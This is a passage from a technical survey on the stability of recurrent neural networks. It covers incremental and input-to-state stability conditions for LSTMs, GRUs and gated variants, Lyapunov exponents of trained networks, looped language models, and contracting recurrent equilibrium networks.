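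ISS in turn implies that every run converges to zero when the input is zero.

A system whose runs all converge to one target need not be incrementally stable. *Convergent systems vs. incremental stability* (Rüffer, van de Wouw and Mueller, 2013) gives a counterexample in the plane, where runs spiral in towards a moving target and circle faster the farther out they are. Two runs that start about 100 units from the target and 0.05 apart are on opposite sides of it half a time unit later, 121 units apart. Both still converge to the target. But pairs that start farther out can begin even closer together and temporarily separate by an arbitrarily large distance, so no single β can bound the separation for every pair.

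On a bounded set of states this cannot happen, and Rüffer and colleagues prove that convergence to one run then does imply incremental stability. Most gated networks have bounded states, so they meet this condition. However, the theorem covers continuous time and one input sequence, while a certificate for a learned model needs one β that works for all input sequences.

### A neuron with two stable points

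The state of the single neuron h_{t+1} = tanh(2h_t + u_t) always stays between −1 and 1. With zero input, the neuron has fixed points at about 0.96, 0 and −0.96. The slope of the update at the outer two is about 0.17, so small deviations from them shrink to about a sixth of their size at each step. At zero the slope is 2, so small deviations double.

Suppose that the nominal run rests at 0.96 and an error pushes the state down. The table shows the distance from the nominal run for errors of two sizes:

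| Steps after the error | Error of 0.9 | Error of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.732 | 1.125 |
| 4 | 0.270 | 1.528 |
| 6 | 0.015 | 1.883 |
| 8 | 0.0004 | 1.914 |

The smaller error leaves the state at 0.06, which is still positive, so the neuron recovers, but the larger one takes it to −0.04, and it settles at −0.96. The neuron fails to recover if an error pushes its state below zero, so when the state is at 0.001, a downward error of 0.002 is enough.

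The squared distance to 0.96 is a Lyapunov function only for positive states. It falls at every step from any such state, which proves that the neuron recovers from every error that leaves its state positive. A test that injected only small errors into a settled neuron would find rapid recovery every time.

The neuron is not incrementally stable, because runs that start on opposite sides of zero do not converge to each other. It is not even ISS, although its state always stays in the interval. At zero input, ISS requires every run to approach zero, but a run that starts at 0.001 approaches 0.96.

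Weaker "practical" versions of these properties add a constant to the right-hand side. The neuron satisfies practical ISS with a constant of 1 and practical incremental ISS with a constant of 2, but so does any neuron whose state stays between −1 and 1. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems* (Sangeerth, Ghosh and Jagtap, 2026) raises this problem about earlier controllers for systems with unknown dynamics. Those controllers keep every run inside a safe set, but their corrections can differ between two runs, and the proofs cover the difference with a constant that may be too large to be useful. The paper removes the constant by measuring distance in coordinates that send the boundary of the safe set to infinity. Its guarantee holds with high probability, under assumptions about the learned model's error.

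Incremental stability also depends on the inputs. If a constant input exceeds about 0.53 in magnitude, one of the neuron's two stable points disappears. The neuron is incrementally stable for inputs between 0.6 and 1, because all runs end up near the upper limit and merge, but not for inputs between −1 and 1. A stability claim for a network with fixed weights therefore means little without a stated range of inputs.

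### LSTMs

The two standard gated networks are the long short-term memory (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU). A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the input and the state, using the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^{−x}). An LSTM has a cell c_t and an output q_t, which together form its latent state:

c_{t+1} = g_f ∘ c_t + g_i ∘ tanh(W_c u_t + U_c q_t + b_c)

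q_{t+1} = g_o ∘ tanh(c_{t+1})

The sign ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The forget gate g_f sets how much of the old cell state to keep, the input gate g_i sets how much new content to add, and the output gate g_o sets how much of the cell state to pass to the rest of the network.

Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano derived an ISS condition for LSTM networks and used it for safety verification in *LSTM Neural Networks* (2019). ISS ensures that the outputs stay bounded, and random simulations then estimate their range. The resulting bound is probabilistic, so it covers inputs drawn from the same distribution as the simulations but not inputs that an attacker selects.

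Terzi, Bonassi and colleagues (2019) extended the analysis to incremental ISS in *Learning Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks*. Their proofs start from an upper bound F on the forget gate, σ(W_f u_t + U_f q_t + b_f). The inputs have a known limit u_max and q_t lies between −1 and 1, so the argument of the sigmoid cannot exceed s, the largest row sum of absolute values in [W_f u_max, U_f, b_f]. The bound is therefore F = σ(s), which is below 1. I and O are the corresponding bounds for the input and output gates.

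One step then gives ‖c_{t+1}‖ ≤ F‖c_t‖ + I‖U_c‖‖q_t‖, plus terms for the input and the bias, and ‖q_t‖ is at most O‖c_t‖. The cell's own contribution to its next value shrinks if

F + O·I·‖U_c‖ < 1

and this is the ISS condition.

Two runs can also disagree about the gates, which adds terms to the incremental condition. Let C bound the magnitude of the new content tanh(W_c u_t + U_c q_t + b_c), and let X bound the magnitude of tanh(c_t). Define

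G = I‖U_c‖ + ¼‖U_i‖C + ¼‖U_f‖ · I·C/(1 − F)

The factor ¼ is the steepest slope of the sigmoid. Terzi and colleagues' condition for incremental ISS reduces to

F + O·G + ¼(1 − F)X‖U_o‖ < 1

A forget gate near 1 makes old errors decay slowly. It also lets the cell state grow to as much as I·C/(1 − F), so a small difference in the gate's value between two trajectories can be multiplied by a large number.

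The test system was a simulated chemical reactor in which a controller adjusts an alkaline flow to regulate pH. Terzi and colleagues trained an LSTM with seven units on noisy data, sampled every 10 seconds, and added a loss term that pushed it towards satisfying the condition. The trained network reached a fit of 96.5% on test data, where 100% is perfect and 0% is no better than always predicting the average. F was 0.82, and the left side of the condition was 0.95. The same analysis gives a decay factor of 0.95 per step, so the bound on an error halves about every 14 steps, or a little over two minutes.

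The trained network met the condition with gates that barely depended on its own state. The matrices that connect the output q_t to the three gates, U_f, U_i and U_o, each had a norm of 0.01, compared with 0.4 for U_c.

Terzi and colleagues also proved that a controller built on the LSTM stabilizes the reactor if the reactor behaves exactly like the LSTM. In simulation, the controller followed its targets well, but the estimated pH stayed slightly off near pH 8, where the model and the reactor differed.

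### GRUs

A GRU mixes its old state with a candidate for the new one:

h_{t+1} = z ∘ h_t + (1 − z) ∘ tanh(W_r u_t + U_r(g_f ∘ h_t) + b_r)

Here z is the update gate, and the forget gate g_f acts inside the candidate. Since each new entry is a weighted average of two numbers between −1 and 1, a state that starts in that range stays there.

Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, prove that a one-layer GRU is ISS if F‖U_r‖ < 1, where ‖·‖ now means the largest row sum of magnitudes. For states between −1 and 1 it is incrementally ISS if

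‖U_r‖(F + ¼‖U_f‖) < 1 − ¼‖U_z‖(1 + R)/(1 − Z)

where Z bounds the update gate and R bounds the magnitude of the candidate. The inequality follows from what one step does to an error. The copied part of the state keeps a fraction z of it. The candidate passes on at most ‖U_r‖(F + ¼‖U_f‖) of it, weighted by 1 − z. And the error can alter z itself, which shifts the mix between the old state and the candidate, and these can be 1 + R apart. The total must be less than the original error. A deep GRU is incrementally ISS if every layer satisfies the condition.

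Bonassi and colleagues tested the condition on a simulated system of four connected water tanks fed by two pumps, with sensors on only two of the tanks. They trained two three-layer GRUs, one with a penalty for violating the condition and one without:

| | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average fit on test data | 97.05% | 97.21% |
| Training epochs | 640 | 383 |
| Excess over the condition (must be below 0) | below −0.05 | above 3,000 |

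The guarantee barely reduced accuracy, though it made training longer. But the effect of the tanks' initial levels fades over time, which Bonassi and colleagues checked with 2,000 random simulations, so the penalty pushed the network towards a property that the true system already had. They limit their conclusion about accuracy to systems with this property.

An excess of 3,000 does not show that the unpenalized network is unstable, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The factor 1/(1 − Z) can also become very large. If the row sum in the update gate's bound is 9, the factor is about 8,100, even if the gate never comes close to that bound in use.

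The bounds also ignore the sign of the bias. A forget gate with a bias of −5 and small weights is almost always nearly shut, with a value of about 0.007, but the formula uses the magnitude 5 and gives F = 0.993. F can never be below 0.5, so the ISS condition fails for every GRU in which ‖U_r‖ is 2 or more, even if its forget gate is permanently shut. Keeping the sign of the bias would give a valid and tighter bound without extra computation.

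*Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) criticizes these conditions in general as conservative because they rely on worst-case norms and global Lipschitz constants. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (2025) relaxes the ISS condition for LSTMs by restricting the initial state to one of a series of invariant sets, which trajectories never leave. The first set recovers Terzi and colleagues' condition, and later sets give weaker conditions.

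### Stability by design

Instead of checking a condition or adding a penalty, one can choose an update that satisfies the condition for all weights. De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos-Free Networks Are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks*, study an architecture that Thomas Laurent and James von Brecht proposed in 2017 for language modeling. The Chaos-Free Network has the update

h_{t+1} = g_f ∘ tanh(h_t) + g_i ∘ tanh(W u_t + b)

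The new content depends only on the input, and the state enters through tanh(h_t) and the two gates. All entries of the state stay between −2 and 2, so the forget gate again has a bound F below 1. Since |tanh(x)| is at most |x|,

‖h_{t+1}‖ ≤ F‖h_t‖ + ‖W‖‖u_t‖ + ‖b‖

The effect of the initial state decays like F^t, and the inputs and bias together contribute at most (‖W‖ max ‖u_s‖ + ‖b‖)/(1 − F). Every Chaos-Free Network is therefore ISS, whatever its weights.

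For incremental ISS, De Carli and colleagues need a further condition,

F + ¼‖R_f‖ + ¼‖R_i‖H < 1

where R_f and R_i are the weights from the state to the forget and input gates, and H bounds the magnitude of the new content. The Chaos-Free Networks that they trained without a penalty consistently violated it. This alone does not prove that those networks lack the property, since the condition is only sufficient. But a network with one unit shows that some do lack it. Fix the forget gate at 0.5 and the new content at 0.9, and let the input gate be σ(10h_t − 5):

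h_{t+1} = 0.5 tanh(h_t) + 0.9 σ(10h_t − 5)

This update has stable resting points near 0.014 and 1.335. Runs that start below about 0.37 go to the lower one, and those that start above it go to the upper one, so an error that moves the state across that threshold is permanent. The unit is still ISS in De Carli and colleagues' sense because the bias b is an input in their definition, as it is in the definitions for LSTMs and GRUs. To produce new content of 0.9, b must be about 1.47, and the ISS bound then settles at about 2.9. Both resting points are well within that bound, as would be any state the network can reach.

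De Carli and colleagues' remedy, the Decoupled-Gate Network, sets R_f and R_i to zero, so that the gates depend only on the layer's input. Terzi and colleagues' penalty had pushed an LSTM most of the way to the same design. The left side of the condition becomes F, which is below 1 for any weights, so the network is always incrementally ISS and needs no penalty or check after training. Gates that depend only on the input would not be enough by themselves, since errors grew in a network with such gates in Chung and colleagues' experiment. In a Decoupled-Gate layer, the old state also affects the new one only through the forget gate, which shrinks its effect.

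Stacking layers restores some flexibility, because each layer's gates depend on the state of the layer below. The stack is still incrementally ISS, but an error can grow before it decays, because lower layers pass their decaying errors upward. The bound for the stack is the slowest layer's decay multiplied by a polynomial in t.

On the pH reactor, with seven units in each network, the Decoupled-Gate Network reached a fit of 95.6%, compared with 96.1% for the Chaos-Free Network and 96.5% for Terzi and colleagues' LSTM. On the four tanks, De Carli and colleagues trained three-layer networks on 45 splits of the data. The average fit was 92.55% for the Decoupled-Gate Network and 94.03% for the Chaos-Free Network. Leaving out the first 25 of the 5,000 test steps raised these averages to 95.50% and 96.22%, so more than half of the Decoupled-Gate Network's squared error came from those 25 steps,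 before the effect of a wrong starting state had faded. The GRU's 97% on the tanks came from different data, so it is not directly comparable.

The guarantee holds for all weights, but the rate depends on them. F is again σ(s), where s is now the largest row sum of magnitudes in the forget gate's input weights and bias, with the weights counted double because a layer's inputs can reach 2. With s = 5, the bound on an error in a single layer halves every 103 steps. With s = 10, halving takes about 15,000 steps, and the factor 1/(1 − F), which multiplies the effect of a persistent input error, is about 22,000. For a state that stays between −2 and 2, such a bound is uninformative. De Carli and colleagues do not report F for their trained networks.

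## Lyapunov exponents and other measurements on trained networks

When a certificate can't be obtained for a large trained network, researchers can still run the network and measure how fast small errors grow. The usual measure is the Lyapunov exponent, the long-run average exponential rate at which an infinitesimal error grows or shrinks along one run.

Let J_t be the Jacobian of the update at step t. After T steps, a tiny error δ has become J_T ⋯ J_2 J_1 δ. The largest exponent is

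λ = lim (1/T) ln ‖J_T ⋯ J_2 J_1‖ as T → ∞

and it corresponds to an average factor of e^λ per step. With λ = −0.1 a small error halves about every seven steps, and with λ = 0.1 it doubles about every seven.

The error whose growth defines a Lyapunov exponent has to be infinitesimal. In a network with bounded states, any finite error eventually stops growing because the states cannot get farther apart. Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020) point out in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* that a finite error's average growth rate over an infinite run would be zero even if the network were chaotic.

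A state with n entries has n exponents, which together form the Lyapunov spectrum. The largest is the growth rate of a typical small error. The sum of the two largest is the growth rate of a small area spanned by two errors, the sum of the three largest is the growth rate of a small volume spanned by three, and so on.

Because the definition multiplies the Jacobians in order, the Lyapunov exponent detects instability that the eigenvalues of single steps do not show. For example, alternating the matrices B and Bᵀ gives a largest exponent of +0.75, even though all their eigenvalues are 0.5.

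### Estimating the spectrum

Multiplying the Jacobians directly fails after a while. Every column of the product turns towards the fastest-growing direction, and rounding wipes out the information about the others. The standard algorithm avoids this by making the columns perpendicular again as it goes:

1. Choose a starting state and a matrix Q whose columns are perpendicular and of length 1. Each column is an error direction.
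2. Advance the state by one step, compute the Jacobian J there, and multiply to get JQ.
3. Factor JQ into a new matrix Q with perpendicular columns of length 1 and an upper triangular matrix R with positive diagonal entries. The entry R_ii is the stretching in direction i, after removal of any part that lies along the earlier directions.
4. Add ln R_ii to a running total for each i, and repeat from step 2 with the new Q.
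5. After T steps, divide each total by T.

Engelken and colleagues discard the first part of the run to give the state time to reach its long-run behaviour and Q time to align with the right directions. They factor only every few steps, which saves time without losing accuracy as long as the columns have not become nearly parallel.

An upper limit on λ takes less computation to find. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) uses the fact that the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, so λ cannot exceed the average of ln ‖J_t‖. A negative average therefore means that λ is negative, but λ can still be negative when the average is positive. For example, if every J_t is the matrix with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9), the average is 1.64 and λ is −0.11.

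### What a negative exponent leaves open

In a contracting network, the norm of the product of Jacobians over T steps is at most Kα^T, so every Lyapunov exponent is at most ln α. A positive exponent on even one run therefore disproves contraction, although a negative exponent doesn't prove it.

The exponent is an average over a long run, during which errors can grow a great deal. Suppose that in every 100 steps a network shrinks errors by a factor of 0.8 for 90 steps and then doubles them for 10. Its exponent is −0.13, which looks safe, but an error that enters just before the ten bad steps grows about 1,000-fold. The exponent also contains no information about the overshoot constant K.

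Larger errors may behave differently from infinitesimal ones. The neuron h_{t+1} = tanh(2h_t) has a Lyapunov exponent of about −1.8 at each of its two stable resting points, but an error of 1.0 can move it permanently from one to the other. Engelken and colleagues give the same warning about trained networks, which they say often have several stable states.

The largest Lyapunov exponent also depends on the inputs. For the two-neuron tanh network where W has rows (0.9, 1.5) and (−1, −0.9), it is −0.19 at rest with no input and +0.20 under the alternating inputs that saturate one neuron at a time. *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues, 2020) cites a theorem that the exponents are the same for all typical input sequences from the same fixed statistical distribution. The theorem does not cover atypical sequences, which an attacker could send.

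### Spectra of trained networks

Vogt and colleagues trained 512-unit LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace*, using 60 random combinations of learning rate and dropout. They estimated each network's Lyapunov spectrum from ten sequences of 100 steps. The networks whose largest exponent was closest to zero had the lowest error on held-out text.

For 30 LSTMs with 256 units each that predicted human movement from motion-capture data, the average of all the Lyapunov exponents was the better predictor of error, and networks with higher averages tended to have lower error. In both experiments, calculating the exponents took about 4% as long as training.

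An exponent near zero means a long memory, so errors persist as long as information does. At λ = −0.01, a small error takes about 69 steps to halve. If the text result holds more widely, ordinary training will tend to favour networks near the edge of instability, even if nobody intends it. Vogt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the slow directions help because training signals can travel farther back through them.

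Their estimates have two weaknesses as measures of stability. A hundred steps is, as they acknowledge, a short run for a quantity defined by an infinite limit. Their Jacobian for the LSTM also covers only the output q_t and treats the previous cell state as fixed, so the estimate doesn't directly include errors stored in the cell, where an LSTM keeps its long-term memory.

Engelken and colleagues started with random networks, which are easier to analyse. Their neurons follow τ dh/dt = −h + J tanh(h), where J here is a matrix of random weights with standard deviation g/√N for N neurons. In large networks, activity dies out when g is below 1 and is chaotic when g is above 1. Just above this threshold, the largest exponent is about (g − 1)²/2 per time constant τ, so errors grow slowly, taking about 35τ to double at g = 1.2.

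In networks of 1,000 neurons, chaotic activity occupied a set whose dimension was less than 10% of the number of neurons, which implies that fewer than 100 of the 1,000 Lyapunov exponents were positive. Errors shrink on average in most directions, but a random error nearly always has a component in a direction where errors grow, and that component eventually dominates.

Fluctuating input lowered the largest exponent, and strong enough input removed the chaos, so that runs from almost all starting states converged. A network that is chaotic without input can thus be stable in use. The two-neuron network above shows the opposite case, so the exponent is informative only if it is measured on inputs like those the network will receive in use.

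Engelken and colleagues then trained a chaotic network of 200 neurons to produce a sine wave, and its largest exponent became zero. A network that generates a rhythm by itself must have a zero exponent, because an error that shifts the timing neither grows nor fades. Such a network cannot be contracting, because a contracting network with constant input settles at a single resting point.

On a harder task, an oscillation of varying frequency, full-FORCE gave the most negative largest Lyapunov exponent of three training methods tested on networks of 500 neurons. Full-FORCE adjusts all the recurrent weights to match a second network. So the choice of training method affects how quickly a network recovers from small errors, even on the same task.

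Researchers have also applied the idea to ordinary transformers by treating each layer as a time step. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) estimates stretching in Pythia, a family of open language models with published training checkpoints. The average over the layers settled early in training, while the values for individual layers kept changing. Researchers don't yet know whether these values predict robustness to errors.

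### When error growth is correct

A chaotic trajectory stays bounded and never settles into a repeating cycle, and small errors along it grow exponentially, which means its largest Lyapunov exponent is positive. A smooth change of coordinates does not change Lyapunov exponents, so a network that reproduces a chaotic system's long-run behaviour in its own latent state must also have a positive exponent.

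Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021), in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, show that this makes training difficult. Training adjusts each weight θ according to the gradient of the loss, the measure of how wrong the network's outputs are. The loss at step T depends on θ through all the earlier states, so its gradient is a sum over earlier steps r:

∂L_T/∂θ = Σ_r (∂L_T/∂h_T) (J_T ⋯ J_{r+1}) (∂⁺h_r/∂θ)

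The last factor is the direct effect of θ on the state at step r. The middle factor is the same product of Jacobians that defines the exponent.

If the run converges to a stable resting point or cycle, the products of Jacobians in the gradient shrink exponentially and the gradient stays bounded. If it converges to chaos, they grow roughly like e^{λ(T−r)}, where λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent and T−r is the number of time steps the product spans. Mikhaeil and colleagues prove that the gradient then diverges for almost every starting state. The proof covers tanh networks, LSTMs and GRUs, so gates do not prevent the divergence.

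Making the network contracting solves this problem, but the network then models the system incorrectly. All its Lyapunov exponents are negative, so in an open-loop rollout with constant input, its forecast converges to a single fixed point, however irregular the real system is. Two forecasts from slightly different sensor readings converge, although the real outcomes would move apart. A planner that estimated uncertainty by comparing such forecasts would therefore give lower estimates for times further ahead.

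The argument applies to chaos that the network must generate itself. A contracting network that keeps receiving measurements can follow a chaotic signal because the inputs supply the chaos, and it may also predict the signal well a few steps ahead.

Mikhaeil and colleagues make chaotic networks trainable by resetting the latent state at regular intervals to a value computed from the data. Each reset cuts the product of Jacobians. They recommend an interval near ln 2/λ, the time a small error takes to double. On the Lorenz system, an LSTM reproduced the shape of the chaotic motion with a reset every 30 steps, but did poorly with one every 5 or 200 steps. Capping the size of the gradient instead worked much worse.

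They repeated the experiment on temperature records from a weather station in Jena, Germany, after removing trends and yearly cycles. The exponent was about 0.017, which gives a doubling time of about 41 time units, and the best interval was again close to the doubling time. They scored the networks on the geometry and frequencies of the motion they generated rather than on long-range prediction error, which is large even for a perfect copy of a chaotic system.

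### Language models that loop in depth

Some language models apply the same layers many times before producing each token. Each pass through the layers is one step of the recurrence, and the input stays the same from pass to pass. Such a model can have a true fixed point, unlike one that reads new input at every step.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers encode the text, a block of four layers runs repeatedly, and two more layers turn the result into a prediction. The latent state starts as random noise, and the block receives the encoded text again at every pass. The number of passes varied randomly during training, averaging 32. Accuracy on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 0% with one pass to 34.8% with 32, using worked examples in the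 prompt and strict matching of answers.

The training objective did not require the state to settle. Geiping and colleagues tracked it for 128 passes and found that it converged for many tokens. For others, such as the "3" in a question about a three-egg omelette, it went into an orbit. For a few, it drifted steadily in one direction, which the researchers suggest the model could use to count passes. These were selected examples, so they don't show how common each behaviour is.

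In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) measured how often tokens failed to reach a fixed point. Across the GSM8k test set, only about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens failed to do so. The figure rose to 0.14% with a long system prompt that gave the model a persona. For a Llama model retrofitted with a loop, it was 0.00%.

Blayney and colleagues used a loose criterion, however. They counted a token as fixed if at least 90% of its states had a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more with the final state. Two vectors of equal length can pass that test and still differ by 32% of their length, so small orbits would count as fixed points. They chose the thresholds by eye and warn that the exact percentages depend on them. Under all the settings they tried, such behaviour was rare and the persona prompt made it more common.

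Even one persistent orbit would show that Huginn is not contracting for that input, because a contracting model with constant input converges to a single fixed point. In *Beyond Depth Truncation*, Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026) found that Huginn shrank perturbations. They call it a contraction mapping for this reason, but the label is better read as a description of its behavior on the texts they tested. The other four configurations, including two ordinary transformers, amplified perturbations. They also found that training with a varying number of passes does not turn amplification into contraction, so Huginn's stability probably has some other cause.

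It is hard to tell a true orbit from a slow decay, because an oscillation that shrinks by 1% per pass still has 28% of its original size after 128 passes. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) examines whether the oscillations reported in looped models do useful computation or are only transients that die out slowly.

Small changes between passes are also weak evidence of convergence. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) treats a token in Huginn as converged once its state changes by less than 2% per pass. By this test, tokens converge at very different depths, with little relation to their position in the text (rank correlation 0.14). But if errors shrink by a factor of α per pass, the remaining distance to the fixed point can be as much as the last change divided by 1 − α. After a 2% change, that distance can be 20% of the state's length when α = 0.9 and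 twice its length when α = 0.99.

### Why some loops settle and others drift

Blayney and colleagues ran four looped models for 128 passes. Huginn, Parcae and the retrofitted Llama settled quickly, while the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro kept drifting. Only Ouro does not feed the encoded text back in at every pass. In randomly initialised networks, every design was unstable without this repeated input. Adding it stabilised most of them, but not the one with Ouro's arrangement of normalisation layers.

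They explain part of the effect by writing the update as

h_{t+1} = A h_t + B e + R(h_t, e)

where e is the encoded text and R contains the nonlinear layers. Without the repeated input, A is the identity matrix, so the linear part retains every error in full. In three retrofitted models the largest eigenvalue of A had a magnitude between 0.45 and 0.52. This is encouraging but falls short of a stability proof, because R also carries errors forward. If A halves an error and R adds back 0.6 of it, the error grows by 10% per pass.

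To test the effect directly, Blayney and colleagues trained small Parcae models, replacing A with a single number ρ between 0.25 and 1. Training used at most 16 passes. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing and predictions got worse beyond 16 passes, while the stable models' predictions stayed about as good as before.

A looped model can perform well without its state settling. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) describes a language model with 96 million parameters that iterates a self-attention layer. Its largest Lyapunov exponent is 0.196, which means small errors grow by about 22% per step. The model's validation loss was 5.67, close to the 5.58 of a GPT-2 model trained on the same data.

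Researchers disagree about whether looped models should converge. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) argues that stable fixed points are desirable because further passes cannot harm a model that has reached one. Blayney and colleagues consider it unclear whether convergence helps reasoning or restricts it. Results also vary between training runs. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) trained the same small model from five random seeds. In one run, extra passes neither helped nor hurt, while three others solved harder problems with more passes but got worse with still more.

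### Changing the starting state

Restarting a looped model from a different state directly tests whether two runs converge. Geiping and colleagues tried this with Huginn and found the same resting points, orbits and drifts from each of several random starts. This is good evidence that the starting error fades for tokens that settle, but it is less conclusive for tokens that orbit, because two runs can follow the same orbit half a turn apart and never get closer.

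In another experiment, the model started each token from the final state of the previous token instead of from noise, and needed one or two fewer passes on average to converge.

According to *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026), starting from noise during training, together with the repeated input, pushes the model to compute an answer that depends on the text rather than memorise a fixed number of passes. The noise may not be necessary for good performance. In a controlled comparison, *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) found that using a random start instead of starting from the encoded text raised two benchmark scores by more than one point and lowered four by more than one point. The comparison measured accuracy, so it does not show which model recovers better from errors.

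A model can also pass the restart test for a bad reason. In one of two failed attempts to train Huginn, the network learned early to ignore the incoming latent state. Its predictions were equally good after 1 pass and after 32, so an error in the starting state could have done little harm, but the loop was useless. In the other attempt, repeated passes mixed the tokens together until every token in the text had the same latent state.

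## Recurrent networks built to be contracting

A network can fail a test applied after training, when it is too late to do much about it. The Decoupled-Gate Network avoids this problem because it is incrementally stable for any weights, but its state cannot influence its own gates. In a more flexible approach, control theorists train free parameters and compute the network's weights from them using a formula, called a direct parameterisation, that makes the network contracting for any parameter values.

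A model with one linear state, h_{t+1} = a h_t + u_t, can be kept stable by setting a = tanh(θ), because a then stays between −1 and 1 whatever value training gives θ. Stability is harder to guarantee when a is replaced by a matrix. A weighted average of two stable matrices can be unstable, so training that moves from one stable matrix to another may pass through unstable ones.

### Recurrent equilibrium networks

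Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, solve this problem for a broad class of models. A recurrent equilibrium network (REN) connects a linear system to a layer of neurons:

h_{t+1} = A h_t + B z_t + B_u u_t + b_h

z_t = σ(C h_t + D z_t + D_u u_t + b_z)

Here z_t holds the outputs of the neurons, and σ is now any activation with slopes between 0 and 1, such as tanh or ReLU. The model's output y_t is a linear function of h_t, z_t and u_t.

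Since z_t appears on both sides of the second equation, the neurons' outputs must be consistent with one another. This consistency is the equilibrium in the name. In the simpler version, D has nonzero entries only below its diagonal, so each neuron depends only on earlier ones and a program can compute them in order. An ordinary deep network has this form if one lists its neurons layer by layer, so a REN can apply several layers of processing between one state and the next. Setting A = 0, B = I, C = W and D = 0 gives the plain tanh network.

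The contraction proof follows the same route as the LMI for that network. Let Δ again be the difference between the states of two runs with the same inputs, and w the difference between their neuron outputs. The arguments of σ now differ by CΔ + Dw, so the slope inequality becomes

wᵀQ(CΔ + Dw − w) ≥ 0

for any diagonal matrix Q with positive entries. Revay and colleagues call this an incremental quadratic constraint: "incremental" because it compares two runs, and "quadratic" because it replaces the activation with an inequality between products of differences.

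One step later the states differ by AΔ + Bw. The network therefore contracts in the metric M if

(AΔ + Bw)ᵀM(AΔ + Bw) − ΔᵀMΔ + 2wᵀQ(CΔ + Dw − w) < 0

for all Δ and w that are not both zero. The last term plays the same role as before. The inequality also ensures that the equation for z_t has exactly one solution. A factor α² in front of ΔᵀMΔ makes the rate explicit, which is the form that *Physics-informed structured learning of a class of recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses.

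### Reading the weights off a positive definite matrix

For a network that is still in training, the weights, M and Q are all unknown, and the inequality multiplies them together. A change of variables removes the products. Let E be an invertible matrix and N a positive definite one, and define F = EA, G = EB, R = QC and L = QD. The network contracts in the metric M = EᵀN⁻¹E if the matrix H with block rows

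(E + Eᵀ − N, −Rᵀ, Fᵀ)

(−R, 2Q − L − Lᵀ, Gᵀ)

(F, G, N)

is positive definite. This is an LMI, because every unknown now enters linearly. Earlier methods enforced such conditions with a solver during training, which limited them to small networks.

Revay and colleagues instead start from H. They let X be any square matrix of the right size and set

H = XᵀX + εI

with ε a small positive constant. For any nonzero vector v, vᵀHv equals ‖Xv‖² + ε‖v‖², which is positive, so H satisfies the condition for every X. The weights then follow from its blocks:

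1. The bottom row of H gives F, G and N, and the left block of the middle row gives −R.
2. The central block gives Q, as half its diagonal, and L, as the part below the diagonal with its sign reversed.
3. E is half the sum of N and the top-left block. Adding any matrix of the form Y − Yᵀ to it is harmless, because this cancels in E + Eᵀ, so Y is a further free parameter.
4. Finally, A = E⁻¹F, B = E⁻¹G, C = Q⁻¹R and D = Q⁻¹L.

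The remaining weights, which bring in the input and read out the output, do not affect contraction and are free.

With one state and one neuron, X has nine entries. Take the rows (2, 2, 2), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1), with Y zero and ε negligible. Then H has rows (5, 4, 5), (4, 4, 4) and (5, 4, 6), and the recipe gives

h_{t+1} = 0.91 h_t + 0.73 σ(−2h_t + …)

where the dots stand for the input and bias. Depending on the slope of σ, one step multiplies a small error by something between 0.91 and −0.55, so errors always shrink. Multiplying every entry of X by 1,000 would leave these weights unchanged, so a training step that makes the parameters very large does not endanger the guarantee.

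The guarantee does not limit how slowly errors fade. As the first and third columns of X become alike, A approaches 1, and the formula does not prevent this from happening during training. There is also no single upper bound on the overshoot constant K that holds for every network. The rate and K can both be computed after training, since M comes with the weights. Alternatively, an engineer can fix α in advance by replacing N with N/α² in the top-left block. Revay and colleagues divide by α instead, which guarantees the rate α for the squared distance but only √α for the distance. Getting a rate of 0.9 for the distance from their formula therefore requires setting α to 0.81.

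Every X gives a contracting network, so X can be drawn at random. Revay and colleagues do this for a network with 50 states and 500 neurons, then fit only the output weights, as in reservoir computing. They use the network as part of a controller. *Physics-informed structured learning* also chooses the internal matrices before training, so that they satisfy the contraction LMI.

### Limiting the gain

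All contracting RENs have a finite incremental gain, but it can be large, so Schulze and colleagues cap it in the REN they use for their robot arm.

To cap the gain at a chosen γ, let Δu_t and Δy_t be the differences between the inputs and outputs of two runs, and let V_t be the squared distance between their states in the metric M. The stronger condition is

V_{t+1} − V_t ≤ γ‖Δu_t‖² − ‖Δy_t‖²/γ

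If the runs start from the same state, V starts at zero, and it can never be negative. Adding up the inequality over all steps therefore gives

Σ‖Δy_t‖² ≤ γ² Σ‖Δu_t‖²

Adding terms built from the input and output weights to the formula for H makes this condition hold by construction too, so any X again gives a valid model. Schulze and colleagues value having both guarantees throughout training, whether or not the optimiser converges.

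The bound limits the total output error over the whole run, measured as the square root of the sum of squared errors. Suppose γ = 10 and a sensor is off by 0.01 at each of 100 steps. The total input error is then 0.1, and the total output error is at most 1. If the output error is spread evenly, it is at most 0.1 per step, but the bound also allows an error of 1 at a single step and none at the others. A tighter limit on the error at any single step needs a separate argument.

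### Accuracy and sensitivity in two experiments

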